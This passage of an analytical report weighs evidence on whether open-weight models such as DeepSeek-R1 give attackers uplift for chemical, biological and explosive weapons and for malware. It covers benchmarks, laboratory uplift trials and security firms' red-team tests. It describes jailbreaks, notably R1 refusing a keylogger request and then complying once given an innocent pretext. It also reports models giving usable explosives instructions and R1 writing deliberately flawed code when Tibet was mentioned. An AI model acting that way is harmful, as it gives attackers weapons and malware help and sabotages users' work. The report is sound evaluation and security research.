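| Claude Opus 4.8 | 79.5% | 90.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 79.0% | 95.5% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 83.0% | 92.9% |

FrontierScience has short-answer problems at the level of the international science olympiads, and GPQA has graduate-level multiple-choice questions. Both cover physics, chemistry and biology. The standard errors are roughly 2 to 3 points, so the difference between GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.8 on FrontierScience could be chance. All five models scored above 90% on GPQA, so it no longer separates models.

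The open models score close to the closed ones in general science, including the chemistry that an attacker would need to understand, but these scores don't show whether they would give correct answers about weapons. SecureBio's work on closed models suggests that knowledge scores can also overstate practical ability. SecureBio tested a pre-release model with the biology filters turned off, and it beat every expert score on the knowledge tests. Its results on multi-step tasks with biological software were strong but less conclusive.

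### Comparing answers with a web search

Knowledge tests can show what a model knows, but not whether the information it gives an attacker goes beyond public sources. Counter-terrorism specialists at Tech Against Terrorism, a London non-profit that helps technology companies and governments deal with terrorist activity online, tried to measure this directly. Their pilot benchmark compared how 27 models responded to requests that gave different reasons.

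For each question, software ran the equivalent web searches and collected what a competent person could find in a comparable time. The grade for each answer reflected how it differed from this material and, for questions about CBRNE (chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive) weapons, how accurate it was. Fifteen of the 27 models gave at least one CBRNE answer that went beyond what was publicly available online. Nine gave accurate, usable instructions, including for making explosives.

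At least 11 of the 15 must be open-weight, and at least five of the nine, because the pilot included only four closed models.

This is the right comparison, and few other testers have made it. The strength of this evidence depends on where Tech Against Terrorism set the threshold, who applied it and how many answers exceeded it.

#### The threshold

In Tech Against Terrorism's *AI Terrorism Blind Spot* (2026), a press release about the benchmark, "usable uplift" means help beyond what is "easily found by web search". But public information can be hard to find, and a short software search might miss a specialist book or old journal article that contains everything in the model's answer. If the software searched badly, every model would look more dangerous.

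The time limit matters for the same reason, since an attacker who plans for months can search far more than a person who spends an hour. The comparison is therefore better evidence of how much time a model saves than of whether it reveals anything new.

#### The graders

Tech Against Terrorism's press release does not explain who graded the answers, how large a difference had to be to count, or whether the graders knew which material came from a model. Graders who knew might give the model's answer more credit because it is neat and complete, while the search results are separate extracts. It would help to know how often two graders agreed, and how they checked that instructions for a weapon were accurate without trying them.

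#### Single answers

Counting the models that gave at least one answer beyond public information makes the result sensitive to grading errors, because a single error is enough to add a model to the count. If each model gave 20 CBRNE answers and the graders wrongly judged 4% of them to go beyond public information, the chance of at least one such error for a given model would be 1 − 0.96²⁰, or about 56%. That would be about 15 of the 27 models. The 20 and the 4% are hypothetical and the real error rate may be much lower, but the example shows why Tech Against Terrorism should publish the number of answers that crossed the threshold for each model.

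Tech Against Terrorism also judged that around a third of all the responses in the pilot, roughly 800, gave usable help beyond an easy search. That result is harder to explain by a few mistakes, although the 800 also include responses on subjects such as planning and operational security. The extra help was not evenly spread across models, as twelve gave no CBRNE answer that crossed the threshold.

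One accurate answer shows that a model can produce dangerous information, but not that a user would get it or recognise it. If a model gives one right procedure and nine wrong ones, an expert might pick out the right one, but a novice would have to guess. The finding about the nine models is also weak evidence about biological weapons, because the only accurate procedures that Tech Against Terrorism describes are for explosives.

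The pilot would be more convincing if experts graded the model's answers and the search results without knowing which was which, and if it reported the share of each model's answers that were both correct and absent from the search results. A longer search by someone who knows the subject would also help.

### Does it matter if the information is already public?

Sceptics argue that a model can't give an attacker much that wasn't already available, because developers train models mainly on published text. Some of the alarming examples are consistent with this argument, such as R1's answer to Enkrypt AI's toxicology question. On this view, a test that finds correct weapons information in a model has mostly found published information.

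The usual reply is that an attacker needs more than access to the information. Someone has to gather it from many places, work out which parts are wrong, and explain it to a person without the background to understand it. GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, makes this case, arguing that models can troubleshoot, interpret results and guide an inexperienced user through problems in a technical project, compressing years of experience into hours of conversation.

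There is reasonably good evidence that models can gather public information. On a set of computer-based tasks that need both biology and programming skills, every AI agent tested did better than the median expert. The agents did best on tasks that drew on published knowledge and well-documented methods, and less well on one that needed new reasoning. Models are very good at using public knowledge, but they seem to offer less where it runs out.

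The Virology Capabilities Test is the best evidence against the sceptics when it comes to correcting mistakes. The virologists who took it could use the internet and answered questions in their own specialities, but still scored about half as much as the best models have since. If a search engine were a good substitute for a model, they should have done better. However, the test measures a limited form of help, because the correct statements are already on the page. A real user has to notice that something is wrong and describe it before a model can suggest a cause. Models fell short of good experts at finding errors in procedures, which is a reason to doubt that they are equally strong when no one supplies the options.

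The claim about explaining is the hardest to check with a knowledge test, because the value of an explanation depends on the user. A clear explanation of a public textbook might help a novice a great deal but not help a virologist at all. Novices are also the least able to spot wrong answers. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 48%, so it got about half of the virology questions wrong, and a user who acted on those wrong answers could lose weeks of work. Researchers can only find out whether the good advice helps more than the bad advice harms by giving people a model and watching what they manage to do.

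## Whether the help lets a novice do more in a laboratory

In the largest published laboratory trial, novices with AI models completed no more of the main sequence of work than novices with only the internet. But on written and computer-based tasks, novices with models have done much better than those without. All the models named in these trials are closed, so the trials provide only indirect evidence about DeepSeek-R1 and its successors.

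### How an uplift trial works

Researchers can't ask volunteers to make a biological weapon, so they use a proxy task, which is harmless work that needs similar skills. They randomly assign volunteers to a group with a model and the internet or a control group with the internet alone. If volunteers could choose, the most motivated might pick the model, and their success would look like the model's effect. Random assignment leaves only chance differences between the groups, and a statistical test can estimate how often chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed.

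The researchers also name a primary endpoint, the outcome that will answer the main question, and register it before they see the results. Otherwise they could measure 20 outcomes and report only the best, which might look significant just by chance.

Hong and colleagues ran a trial of this kind in the summer of 2025 for Active Site, a research organisation in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Models were already beating experts on biology tests. But it was still unclear whether a novice could use one to do laboratory work they could not otherwise do, as one of the researchers explained in a post for METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models.

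The 153 participants had at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. Most were undergraduates, and about half came from biological sciences. Over eight weeks, they had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory to work on five tasks: measuring small volumes of liquid accurately, keeping human cells alive, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus, and measuring an amount of RNA. Together, the tasks resemble the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence, but Hong and colleagues kept them separate and used only harmless materials.

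Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions, and had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them. The primary endpoint was completing all three middle tasks, which involved cells, DNA and virus.

The group with models could use Anthropic's Claude 4 models, Google's Gemini 2.5 and several OpenAI models, including o3 and, from August, GPT-5. All of these models are closed, and the trial's network blocked models from other companies. The companies' safety classifiers were off, so blocked answers probably explain little of the result.

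### Four successes against five

Only 4 of the 77 people with models finished (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without (6.6%), so the ratio of the two rates was 0.79. If two more people with models had finished, their rate would have been 7.8% and the ratio 1.18, and the models would have appeared to help a little.

The ratio of the success rate with models to the control group's 6.6% has a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62, which corresponds to a success rate with models of about 1.6% to 17%. The result is therefore compatible with models cutting a novice's chances by three quarters or more than doubling them.

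The trial does count against very large gains. When Hong and colleagues planned it, they assumed that 18.8% of the control group and 40.4% of the group with models would finish, a difference of 21.6 percentage points. Subject experts and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) expected 12% of the control group and 27% of the group with models to finish, a difference of 15 points. The interval for the actual difference runs from 9.9 points in favour of the control group to 6.9 points in favour of the group with models, so both predicted differences were well outside it.

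A smaller gain could easily have gone unnoticed. Hong and colleagues calculate that, with so few successes in the control group, they had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. The number of people needed in each group is approximately

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] / (p₁ − p₀)²,

where p₀ is the success rate without the model and p₁ the rate with it. For a one-sided test, z₁ is 1.645 if researchers accept a 5% risk of a false alarm, and z₂ is 1.282 if they want a 90% chance of detecting a real effect. The rates that the researchers expected give about 72 people per group, close to the 75 they planned for. Doubling the actual control rate from 6.6% to 13.2% gives about 350. A trial that could reliably detect such a doubling would need some 700 people, each spending eight weeks in a laboratory.

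Smaller trials can show even less. In the pilot behind *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory with no laboratory experience could use either the internet alone or the internet and OpenAI's o1. If the groups were the same size, four successes out of five against none out of five would only just have reached statistical significance at the usual threshold (two-sided p ≈ 0.048).

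### Signs of a smaller effect

The results for individual tasks are more favourable to the models. The counts below are the whole numbers that fit the ratios and differences Hong and colleagues published.

| Task | With models (77 people) | Internet only (76 people) | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring liquids | 63 (81.8%) | 59 (77.6%) | 1.05 (0.89–1.25) |
| Keeping cells alive | 53 (68.8%) | 42 (55.3%) | 1.25 (0.97–1.62) |
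| Assembling DNA | 12 (15.6%) | 14 (18.4%) | 0.85 (0.42–1.69) |
| Producing the virus | 14 (18.2%) | 9 (11.8%) | 1.54 (0.72–3.29) |
| Measuring RNA | 8 (10.4%) | 5 (6.6%) | 1.58 (0.57–4.43) |

The group using models did better on four of the five tasks, but every interval includes 1, the value for no effect. The clearest gain was in cell culture, with a p-value of 0.059. The researchers did not adjust for having tested several tasks. If models had no effect, at least one of five independent tasks would produce a p-value that low about 26% of the time.

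Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the difference in cell culture was larger, with 51 of 64 succeeding with models and 40 of 64 without. But excluding people who left early can make the groups less comparable, because people may leave for reasons connected with the help they were getting. Half of the group with models had finished the cell culture task by about day 31, compared with day 45 for the control group.

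Hong and colleagues then combined all five tasks in a Bayesian model that allowed for differences in task difficulty and personal skill. They estimated that access to AI models makes success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The estimated probability of any gain was 85.5%. They decided on this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so the result is better treated as a hypothesis for the next trial than as a finding.

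The same Bayesian model estimates a gain of only 1.32 for the three core tasks together. If a gain of 1.4 had applied independently to each task, the chance of completing all three would have risen by a factor of 1.4³, or about 2.7. The estimate is probably lower because the language models helped so little with DNA assembly, which nobody could skip, and one stage where models don't help can hold back a whole project.

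People with models also got further on tasks they failed to finish. The researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of the steps, more people with models than without got that far. But a few persistent people could account for a lead on many steps, because anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has usually passed the first four. Still, a person who gets further in eight weeks might finish the task if given sixteen.

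Among the people who had access to the models, neither the amount of text they exchanged with a model nor the number of photographs they uploaded predicted success with cell culture. This is some evidence against a strong effect, but people who are struggling may ask for more help, which could hide a real benefit.

### Trials that end with a written plan

In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven developers and listed such a trial for only one, Anthropic. The institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, found none for DeepSeek, Meta or Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), all of which publish open weights. OpenAI had studied people on written planning tasks in early 2024, before reasoning models appeared.

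Participants in Anthropic's trials produced only a written document, a comprehensive plan for acquiring a biological weapon, which they had up to two days to draft. The control group had basic internet resources, and the other group also had Claude with its safeguards removed. According to the Future of Life Institute, each group had eight to ten people, and the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric covering the main steps.

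Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told TIME that people with Claude Opus 4 performed at a "significantly greater" level than people with Google search or earlier models (*New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*). Anthropic released Opus 4 in May 2025 under ASL-3, a stricter set of protections for models that could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make such weapons. Epoch AI notes that Anthropic called this step "precautionary and provisional", so it was not claiming that Opus 4 could definitely give that much help. Anthropic has since added a virology uplift trial to its tests for ASL-4, the next level.

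With groups this small, one unusually good participant can shift the average considerably: in a group of eight, someone who scores 90% instead of 30% raises it by 7.5 points. The ratio between two average scores is also hard to interpret, because no plan can score more than 100%. If the control group averages 25%, the ratio can't exceed 4 however good the model is, so a threshold of five, for example, would be impossible to reach.

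### Novices at a computer

The best evidence of a large gain for novices comes from *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, a study by Scale AI (a company that tests models and supplies training data), SecureBio and others. Ten people with backgrounds in subjects such as English, film and psychology answered written questions from six biology and general-knowledge tests, alternating between using models and not using them. Another 47 people with scientific or technical backgrounds and some programming experience did longer tasks on a computer, usually one each, and the researchers assigned each person to work either with models or without them.

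| Test | Internet only | With models | Experts with internet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% | 22.2% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% | 31.0% |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | not given here | 25.3% | 32.5% |

The ten people who took these written tests scored far better with models, and on the first two tests they outscored the experts. They used o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4 and other models, and the models the researchers single out are closed. The sample is small, but each person answered many questions both with and without models, so differences in ability between people matter less than they would with separate groups.

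Models gave no gain on one long virology problem, where people without them scored 58.2% and people with them scored 53.4%. Everybody had received the published paper that describes the method. The researchers suggest that this left participants to interpret the right source rather than find it. If they are right, much of the models' benefit on written tasks comes from finding the right material quickly. The comparison has a flaw, because the participants' prompt accidentally left out a section that the scoring rubric relied on, but this affected both groups.

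The study's evidence on safeguards is weaker. The researchers report that 89.6% of participants with access to models gave no indication of difficulty getting past safeguards, and conclude that these hardly hinder misuse at present. But the figure comes from software that searched participants' written comments for complaints, so it may miss people who met refusals and didn't mention them. Most of the questions were also ordinary biology test questions, which a model has little reason to refuse.

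### Why plans and bench work give different answers

Claude Opus 4 made a large difference to written plans, but when Hong and colleagues gave people access to it and other models, they did no better on the main laboratory outcome. The model alone can't explain the difference between these results, although the laboratory participants also used Google's and OpenAI's models, and Claude accounted for only about a quarter of the text generated.

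Part of the difference comes from scoring, because a plan earns marks for each correct part, while an experiment usually needs every part to be correct. Suppose a procedure has ten steps, and a novice gets each one right 40% of the time without a model and 70% with one. If each step is marked separately, the average score rises from 40% to 70%. If the errors are independent, the chance of completing all ten steps rises from about 0.01% to 2.8%. With 75 people in each group, researchers would expect about two successes with the model and none without it, and couldn't distinguish that difference from chance.

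In the computer-based study, models working alone often outscored novices using them, which suggests that people sometimes rejected good advice or failed to ask for it. In a laboratory, though, a person has to recognise the right bottle, hold the pipette and notice when something looks wrong.

That last kind of skill, tacit knowledge, is hard to put into words. Examples include keeping cells free of contamination and judging by eye whether they are healthy. Both groups in the laboratory trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, and Hong and colleagues suggest that a demonstration may convey such skills better than text.

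The task results don't fit this explanation well, though. Keeping cells alive was expected to be difficult because it depends on hands-on technique, yet more than half of the control group managed it. It was also the task where models seemed to help most. Assembling DNA depends more on analysing sequences and choosing materials, which seems better suited to a model, but the models often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. People with models asked for their first materials sooner but asked for the correct ones at about the same rate as everyone else.

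So at least some of the gap between tests and bench work came from wrong answers rather than poor manual skill. Better models can correct wrong answers much more easily than they can teach a person to handle a pipette. The researchers mention newer biology-specific tools that make fewer mistakes with sequences.

Novices may also be poor at getting help from a model. Participants had four hours of training, and 40% of those with models never uploaded a photograph. Someone without a background in the subject may not know what to ask next or notice that an answer is incomplete. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate, because people are becoming more familiar with models and attackers could use better tools.

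The trial was easier than a real attack in some ways, because participants didn't have to find a laboratory, buy equipment, obtain materials or join the separate tasks into one project. It was harder in others, because they could work only during their sessions and had to stop after eight weeks.

### People who are not novices

A trial of novices can't show how much a model helps trained people. Trained people can spot a bad answer and ask precise questions. They are also more likely to succeed without help, so even a small relative gain could matter a great deal. Hong and colleagues point to demonstrations in which AI systems sped up the work of qualified researchers.

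In June 2026, Anthropic warned in its system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", though it judged that the model had not crossed its threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. The warning came within about a year and a half of Dario Amodei's forecast that models might soon become dangerous in this way. It is the developer's own judgement, not a result from a randomised laboratory trial.

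### From closed models to open ones

If open models catch up with closed ones within a few months, a warning about a closed model becomes a forecast about open ones. The argument runs as follows:

1. Mythos 5 without safeguards would significantly help well-resourced attackers.
2. Open models reach the general ability of the best closed models after about four months.
3. Anyone with the weights of an open model can remove its refusals.

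Therefore, from about October 2026, well-resourced attackers should be able to download that help.

The second premise comes from Epoch AI, which has measured an average lag of four months since January 2026 on an index that combines scores from many tests. The average gap was eight points, roughly the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The third premise is widely accepted. The argument is weakest where it infers ability in biology from general ability.

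The lag differs by field. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives six to seven months for cyber capabilities and about seven months for a test of reasoning from photographs of furniture assembly. In one respect, that test resembles laboratory work more than a written exam does, because somebody shows the model a picture of a half-finished job and needs to know what has gone wrong. A lag of seven months would move the date from October 2026 to January 2027.

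Open models could take longer still to match closed ones in biology. Useful advice about experiments depends partly on knowledge that isn't on the internet, and companies that pay specialists to write training data can teach it to their models. OpenAI's gpt-oss, for example, did better than three Chinese open models on unpublished laboratory procedures. A developer of open models might also filter dangerous biology out of its training data, and its model could then match a closed one on general tests but remain well behind on this subject.

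Open models could also catch up more quickly in biology. DeepSeek-R1-0528, released about six weeks after OpenAI's o3, came close to it on SecureBio's biology tests. Closed developers also have reasons to limit what their models can do in dangerous biology, and the gap will shrink if they do so while others don't. Nobody appears to have published a figure for the lag in biology.

Even an exact figure would describe test scores, and the laboratory trial shows that scores are only loosely connected with what people can do. Some models in that trial outscored most virologists, but the best estimate is that the models raised novices' success by a factor of 1.4. An open model with the same scores as Mythos 5 might give less help, for example because it was worse at long conversations about a failed experiment or couldn't read photographs.

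The inference is safer for the models of 2025. Participants in the trial could use o3 and several other strong models, so a third group with only R1-0528 would probably have done no better than the group with models. The trial is therefore reasonable evidence that R1 gave novices little or no extra ability in the laboratory, though it doesn't rule out a doubling of their chances of success.

The trial is much weaker evidence for later open models. GLM-5.2, for example, is about as capable in general as a closed model released four months after the trial ended. No published laboratory trial seems to have used a model from 2026, open or closed.

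Respondents in the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* estimated that a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a future repeat of the trial found that models made novices five times as likely to succeed. They evidently did not expect laboratory skill to translate fully into attacks, which is reasonable, since an attack has other stages and many human-caused outbreaks would be accidents. Their risk estimates moved closer together after they saw the 2025 results and one another's forecasts.

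Researchers could repeat the trial with a third group that uses only an open-weight model, with its refusals removed, and compare it with the internet group and the closed-model group. The main obstacle would be cost, because a third group of 350 people would bring the total to more than 1,000. Counting how far each person gets, instead of only who finishes, would reduce the number of people needed, provided the researchers chose which steps to count before they saw the results.

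## Whether malicious code written by DeepSeek-R1 works

Code is much easier to test than laboratory skill, because anyone with a computer can run it. Yet several of the companies that got malicious code out of DeepSeek-R1 in early 2025 did not report running it. The security company Tenable ran R1's malicious programs and reported in *DeepSeek Deep Dive* (March 2025) that they worked only after specialists had repaired them.

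Most of the evidence comes from companies like Tenable, which sell protection against attacks. *Large Language Model (LLM) for Software Security*, an April 2025 survey, describes academic research on malware written by language models as scarce.

### Insecure code, malicious code and working malware

Reports about R1 often confuse three things.

Insecure code is ordinary software with a weakness that an attacker could exploit. The person who asks for the software wants something legitimate, such as a payment page, and the people at risk are those who use it. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* gives an example. R1 wrote secure code for a routine business task. When CrowdStrike added that the code was for a financial institution based in Tibet, R1's answer had severe security flaws, and part of it was not valid code in the language requested.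 This is worrying for a company that uses R1 as a programming assistant, but it doesn't show whether R1 helps attackers.

Malicious code is code written for a harmful purpose, such as stealing passwords. A model that writes it has complied with a harmful request even if the program fails to start.

Malicious code works if it does what the attacker wants, but it can also work only partly. A program may be valid code but crash when it starts, or run but do nothing useful. It may also work on a tester's machine but fail on a victim's because antivirus software stops it.

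Academic benchmarks mostly measure whether a model writes malicious code. *LLMs Caught in the Crossfire* (2025) tested 29 models, including DeepSeek-R1, on 320 requests for malicious code and graded the answers on a scale up to 4. Most models got the top grade on more than half of the requests, but a high grade does not show that the code runs. Some answers were hard to classify because the code looked normal but had malicious logic hidden in it.

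*CodeMimicry* (2026) ran the Python code that eight models wrote in response to harmful requests. Of the programs from successful attacks, 98.9% were valid Python and 97.1% ran without failing in a sandbox, an isolated environment for testing software. But a Python program can run without failing even if it only defines functions and never uses them. Many of the requests were also for harmful advice rather than software, so the code didn't have to be a complete malicious program. The 97.1% therefore doesn't measure how often the models write working malware.

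### Tenable's keylogger and ransomware

Tenable asked R1 to write a keylogger, which secretly records what somebody types, including passwords, and ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files so that criminals can demand payment for the key.

R1 refused when Tenable's researchers directly asked for a keylogger, and suggested lawful ways to learn about security. It complied once they gave an innocent purpose for the request. After some back and forth, it produced a draft with what Tenable calls "four show-stopping errors". R1 could not fix them when asked, so the researchers repaired the draft themselves.

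The repaired keylogger ran out of sight and recorded what the researchers typed, although it logged every key twice. The researchers had hoped it would also hide from the Windows Task Manager, which lists running programs, but R1 had written no code for this. Tenable thinks a less conspicuous program name would solve most of this problem.

R1 did better when the researchers asked it to improve the repaired program. Its next version, which hid and encrypted the file of recorded keystrokes, had only one critical error. It also wrote a script that successfully decrypted the file. Hiding the keylogger itself was harder, and Tenable got R1's code for this working only with "lots of manual intervention". (CPO Magazine's *New Tenable Report Finds DeepSeek Can Be Jailbroken to Create Malware* says that R1 was one fatal error away from hiding the keylogger. That single error was in the version that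 hid the keystroke file.)

The ransomware was less finished. R1 wrote several samples, but none would compile into a program until the researchers edited the code, and they got only a few to work. To use these in an attack, criminals would also have to get the program onto a victim's network and collect the money. Tenable does not report testing either the keylogger or the ransomware against antivirus software.

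Tenable's experiment shows that R1 could get most of the way to a simple malicious program. It doesn't show how often, because Tenable set two tasks and does not say how many attempts they took. Its researchers also knew what a keylogger should look like, so they could steer R1 with follow-up questions as well as correct its code. Tenable did publish the code and its faults, so other programmers can check its account.

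### Which R1 Tenable tested

Tenable does not say which size of R1 it used, which matters because people use the name for several very different models. Tenable's *Frequently Asked Questions About DeepSeek Large Language Model (LLM)*, published a month earlier, lists seven "DeepSeek R1 models" with 1.5 billion to 671 billion parameters. Only the largest is the full R1. The other six are distilled models, made by further training smaller models from Alibaba and Meta on text written by R1. IBM's *DeepSeek*, a guide to the company's models, warns that these distilled models differ from R1 despite their names.

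Tenable may have used a distilled model. It refers to DeepSeek's models as "local", and CPO Magazine reports that the researchers ran the model themselves. The full R1 takes up 404 GB of disk space and needs several expensive processors, whereas a distilled version with 8 billion parameters takes up 4.9 GB and runs on an ordinary laptop. In the chain of thought that Tenable published, the model also gets the meaning of a standard cryptographic abbreviation wrong, a mistake more typical of small models. This evidence is not conclusive, because a security company can afford the hardware for the full model and large models also make elementary mistakes.

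If Tenable used the version with 8 billion parameters, it tested a model about 84 times smaller than the full R1. The full R1 would probably have written better code, so the number of errors would be weak evidence of how well it performs. The refusal and the reframing would also be evidence about the smaller model, not R1. But the result would be more worrying in another way, because far more people can use a model that drafts a repairable keylogger on a laptop than one that needs a rack of processors.

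If Tenable used the full model, the errors fairly represent what one of the strongest open models of the time could do on these two tasks. Either way, the result is better treated as a minimum for R1's ability than as a maximum.

The same uncertainty affects other tests. For *Recent Jailbreaks Demonstrate Emerging Threat to DeepSeek*, Unit 42's researchers tested one of the largest distilled models. They say they have no reason to believe the versions on the web would respond differently, but they might, because the full R1 is more capable and DeepSeek's own service adds a filter.

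HotHardware's *DeepSeek Test Exposes A Nightmare Of Security And Harmful Content Flaws* reports that a version of R1 failed 93% of PointGuard AI's tests for malware generation. PointGuard AI's *DeepSeek-R1 LLM Security Testing* says only that the company, formerly called AppSOC, tested "a version" of R1 and that its results may not carry over to other versions, so the 93% figure is hard to interpret.

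### Enkrypt AI's 78%

The most widely quoted number on R1's code comes from Enkrypt AI's January 2025 report, which also gave R1 a 13% rate for CBRN content. According to the report, 78% of attacks produced "insecure code".

Enkrypt AI asked R1 to create malicious software in a range of programming languages and to reproduce known malware signatures, which are recognisable patterns that antivirus software looks for. The heading is misleading, because the test wasn't about weaknesses in ordinary software. The 78% combines two very different kinds of help. A new malicious program might get past antivirus software, whereas a copy of a known signature is what that software is built to catch.

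The one example that Enkrypt AI prints is weak. The request was for a short program that stays in a computer's memory after it finishes. Old viruses did this, but so did many ordinary utilities, and the request did not mention a harmful purpose. The request was also for 64-bit code, but R1 wrote a few lines for DOS, an operating system from the 1980s. Current 64-bit versions of Windows can't run DOS programs. If this example is typical of the successes, many of them were answers to harmless programming questions, and some of the code would not have run.

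Nothing in the report indicates that Enkrypt AI ran any of the code. Even so, Capacity's *DeepSeek 'highly vulnerable' to generating harmful content, study reveals* said that R1 was 4.5 times as likely as OpenAI's o1 to generate "functional hacking tools". Enkrypt AI reported the 4.5 figure but did not call the tools "functional".

Enkrypt AI reports that R1's 78% rate was 4.5 times that of o1, 2.5 times that of Claude 3 Opus and 1.25 times that of GPT-4o. These ratios imply rates of about 17% for o1, 31% for Claude 3 Opus and 62% for GPT-4o. R1 was therefore only about 16 percentage points above GPT-4o, a closed model from an American company. R1 was also close to some of its rivals in the academic test of plain cybercrime requests, although those rivals were open models.

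### What the other security companies found

The companies that tested R1's malicious code sell security products. Unit 42 closes its article with an advertisement for Palo Alto Networks' AI security products. *DeepSeek R1 Exposed* (2025), by the cybercrime-tracking company KELA, ends by inviting readers to try AiFort, KELA's product for testing AI models. Tenable's *What is DeepSeek?* (2025) promotes a tool that detects unauthorised use of DeepSeek within a company. Cato Networks, whose *2025 Cato CTRL Threat Report* (2025) announces the rise of the "zero-knowledge threat actor", sells network security.

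| Tester | Model | Code obtained | Did the tester report that it ran? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenable | R1, size not stated | Keylogger and ransomware | Yes, after repairs, but only some of the ransomware |
| Unit 42 | A large distilled model | Scripts for recording keystrokes, stealing data and controlling other machines | No |
| KELA | R1, at least partly through DeepSeek's own chat service | Scripts for stealing card details and passwords | No |
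| Enkrypt AI | R1 | Malware and known signatures, in 78% of attacks | No |
| Cato Networks | R1, V3, Microsoft Copilot and ChatGPT-4o | Program that steals passwords from Google's Chrome browser | Yes, "fully functional" |

These companies gain from alarm about AI, so their reassuring findings are more credible than their alarming ones. The reassuring findings include Tenable's account of the errors and Unit 42's remark that the model's first answer lacked the detail needed to make functional malware. Further questions produced actual scripts, one of which Unit 42 calls "semi-rudimentary". Unit 42 also says that its jailbreaks needed little or no specialised knowledge, but this refers to getting an answer, which is easier than getting an answer that works.

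The malicious scripts that R1 wrote for KELA may not have worked. When KELA also asked R1 for personal details of senior OpenAI employees, R1 filled a table with what KELA believes to be invented data. KELA concludes that some of the model's output is not trustworthy, but it doesn't apply this caution to the scripts, which could also have been convincing but wrong. KELA could easily have run them on an isolated machine.

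Check Point, another security company, is often cited alongside these tests, but its *CPR Finds Threat Actors Already Leveraging DeepSeek and Qwen* reports what its researchers saw criminals doing and does not test R1's code.

#### The password stealer

Cato's result is the strongest evidence that R1 can write working malware. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researcher Proves GenAI Tools Can Develop Google Chrome Infostealers*, Vitaly Simonovich, a Cato researcher with no experience of writing malware, got R1, V3, Copilot and ChatGPT-4o to develop a program that steals login details from Chrome.

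The researcher may have had no experience of writing malware, but he worked professionally in threat intelligence, so he would know what this kind of program has to do and could tell when a draft fell short. This would help him ask useful follow-up questions. Cato's phrase "zero-knowledge" is therefore an exaggeration. The result is still notable, since his skills are much more common than the ability to write malware from scratch.

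Simonovich got malicious code from Microsoft's and OpenAI's products as well as DeepSeek's. This suggests that in early 2025 a persistent user could get such code from leading closed models too.

### Who gains from a flawed draft

One argument that R1 helps nobody very much is that a keylogger with four fatal errors is useless to someone who can't fix it, while someone who can fix it might have been able to write one without R1.

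The argument leaves out people who can program but have never written malware. Most of the errors in the keylogger R1 wrote for Tenable were ordinary programming mistakes, which such people could probably correct with some effort. R1's draft gave them the knowledge they lack, which is how a keylogger works. Consistent with this, Tenable says that R1 offers "a useful compilation of techniques and search terms" that can quickly familiarise people who have never written malicious code with the relevant concepts.

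Tenable's press release, reproduced by KBI.Media as *Tenable Research Finds That DeepSeek R1 Can Be Tricked Into Developing Malware*, goes further and claims that R1 lowers the barrier for people with "little to no coding experience". That is a different group, and Tenable's experiment gives little reason to think they would succeed. It tested neither claim, because no beginners took part.

When code doesn't compile, the error message usually identifies the faulty line, and a user who can't program can still paste the message back into the model. This is a big advantage over biology, where a failed experiment rarely shows what went wrong. But R1 could not fix its own errors even when professionals prompted it, and some errors produce no message because the program runs but does the wrong thing.

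A skilled programmer gains time. This wouldn't matter much for a single attack, but it could allow a criminal to attempt more of them.

#### What happens when the drafts improve

Novices have the most to gain as models make fewer mistakes, so Tenable's failed drafts are poor evidence about what later models do for them. For example, assume that a novice has a 50% chance of fixing each error in a draft, a programmer has a 95% chance, and the errors are independent. With four errors, the novice ends up with a working program about 6% of the time and the programmer about 81%. With one error, the figures are 50% and 95%. The cleaner draft makes the novice eight times as likely to succeed, and the programmer only 1.2 times as likely. These percentages are invented, and somebody who can fix one error can probably fix the next, which would narrow the gap, but novices would still gain more.

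Some evidence already suggests that people with limited skills can get malware working with AI. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybercriminals Eye DeepSeek, Alibaba LLMs for Malware Development*, the Check Point analyst Sergey Shykevich describes the developer of the Funksec ransomware as "not very technical". The developer reused code from other ransomware and got help from AI. When Check Point tested the result, it encrypted files. Shykevich does not say that the AI was DeepSeek's, and the reused code may have mattered more than the model. He expects less skilled criminals to benefit first.

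#### The missing comparison

The gain also depends on what else the person could have used. Unit 42 concedes that information on keyloggers is readily available online, and a beginner who finds a finished program there is better off than one with a broken draft from R1. One possible advantage of a newly written program is that antivirus companies have not seen it before, but Tenable's published results don't show whether R1's code would escape detection.

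Tenable, Unit 42, KELA and Enkrypt AI did not compare people who had R1 with people who had only a search engine. Such a trial would be far cheaper than the one in biology and would take days instead of weeks. Researchers could recruit some people who can't program and some who can but have never written malware, and randomly give half of each group the full R1. Everyone would try to build the same harmless stand-in for a malicious program, and the researchers would run each result, without repairs, on an isolated machine with current antivirus software. Success would be easy to judge, and the trial would also show whether beginners learn the concepts that Tenable says R1 can teach them or only collect code they can't use.

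## Whether open models can carry out attacks
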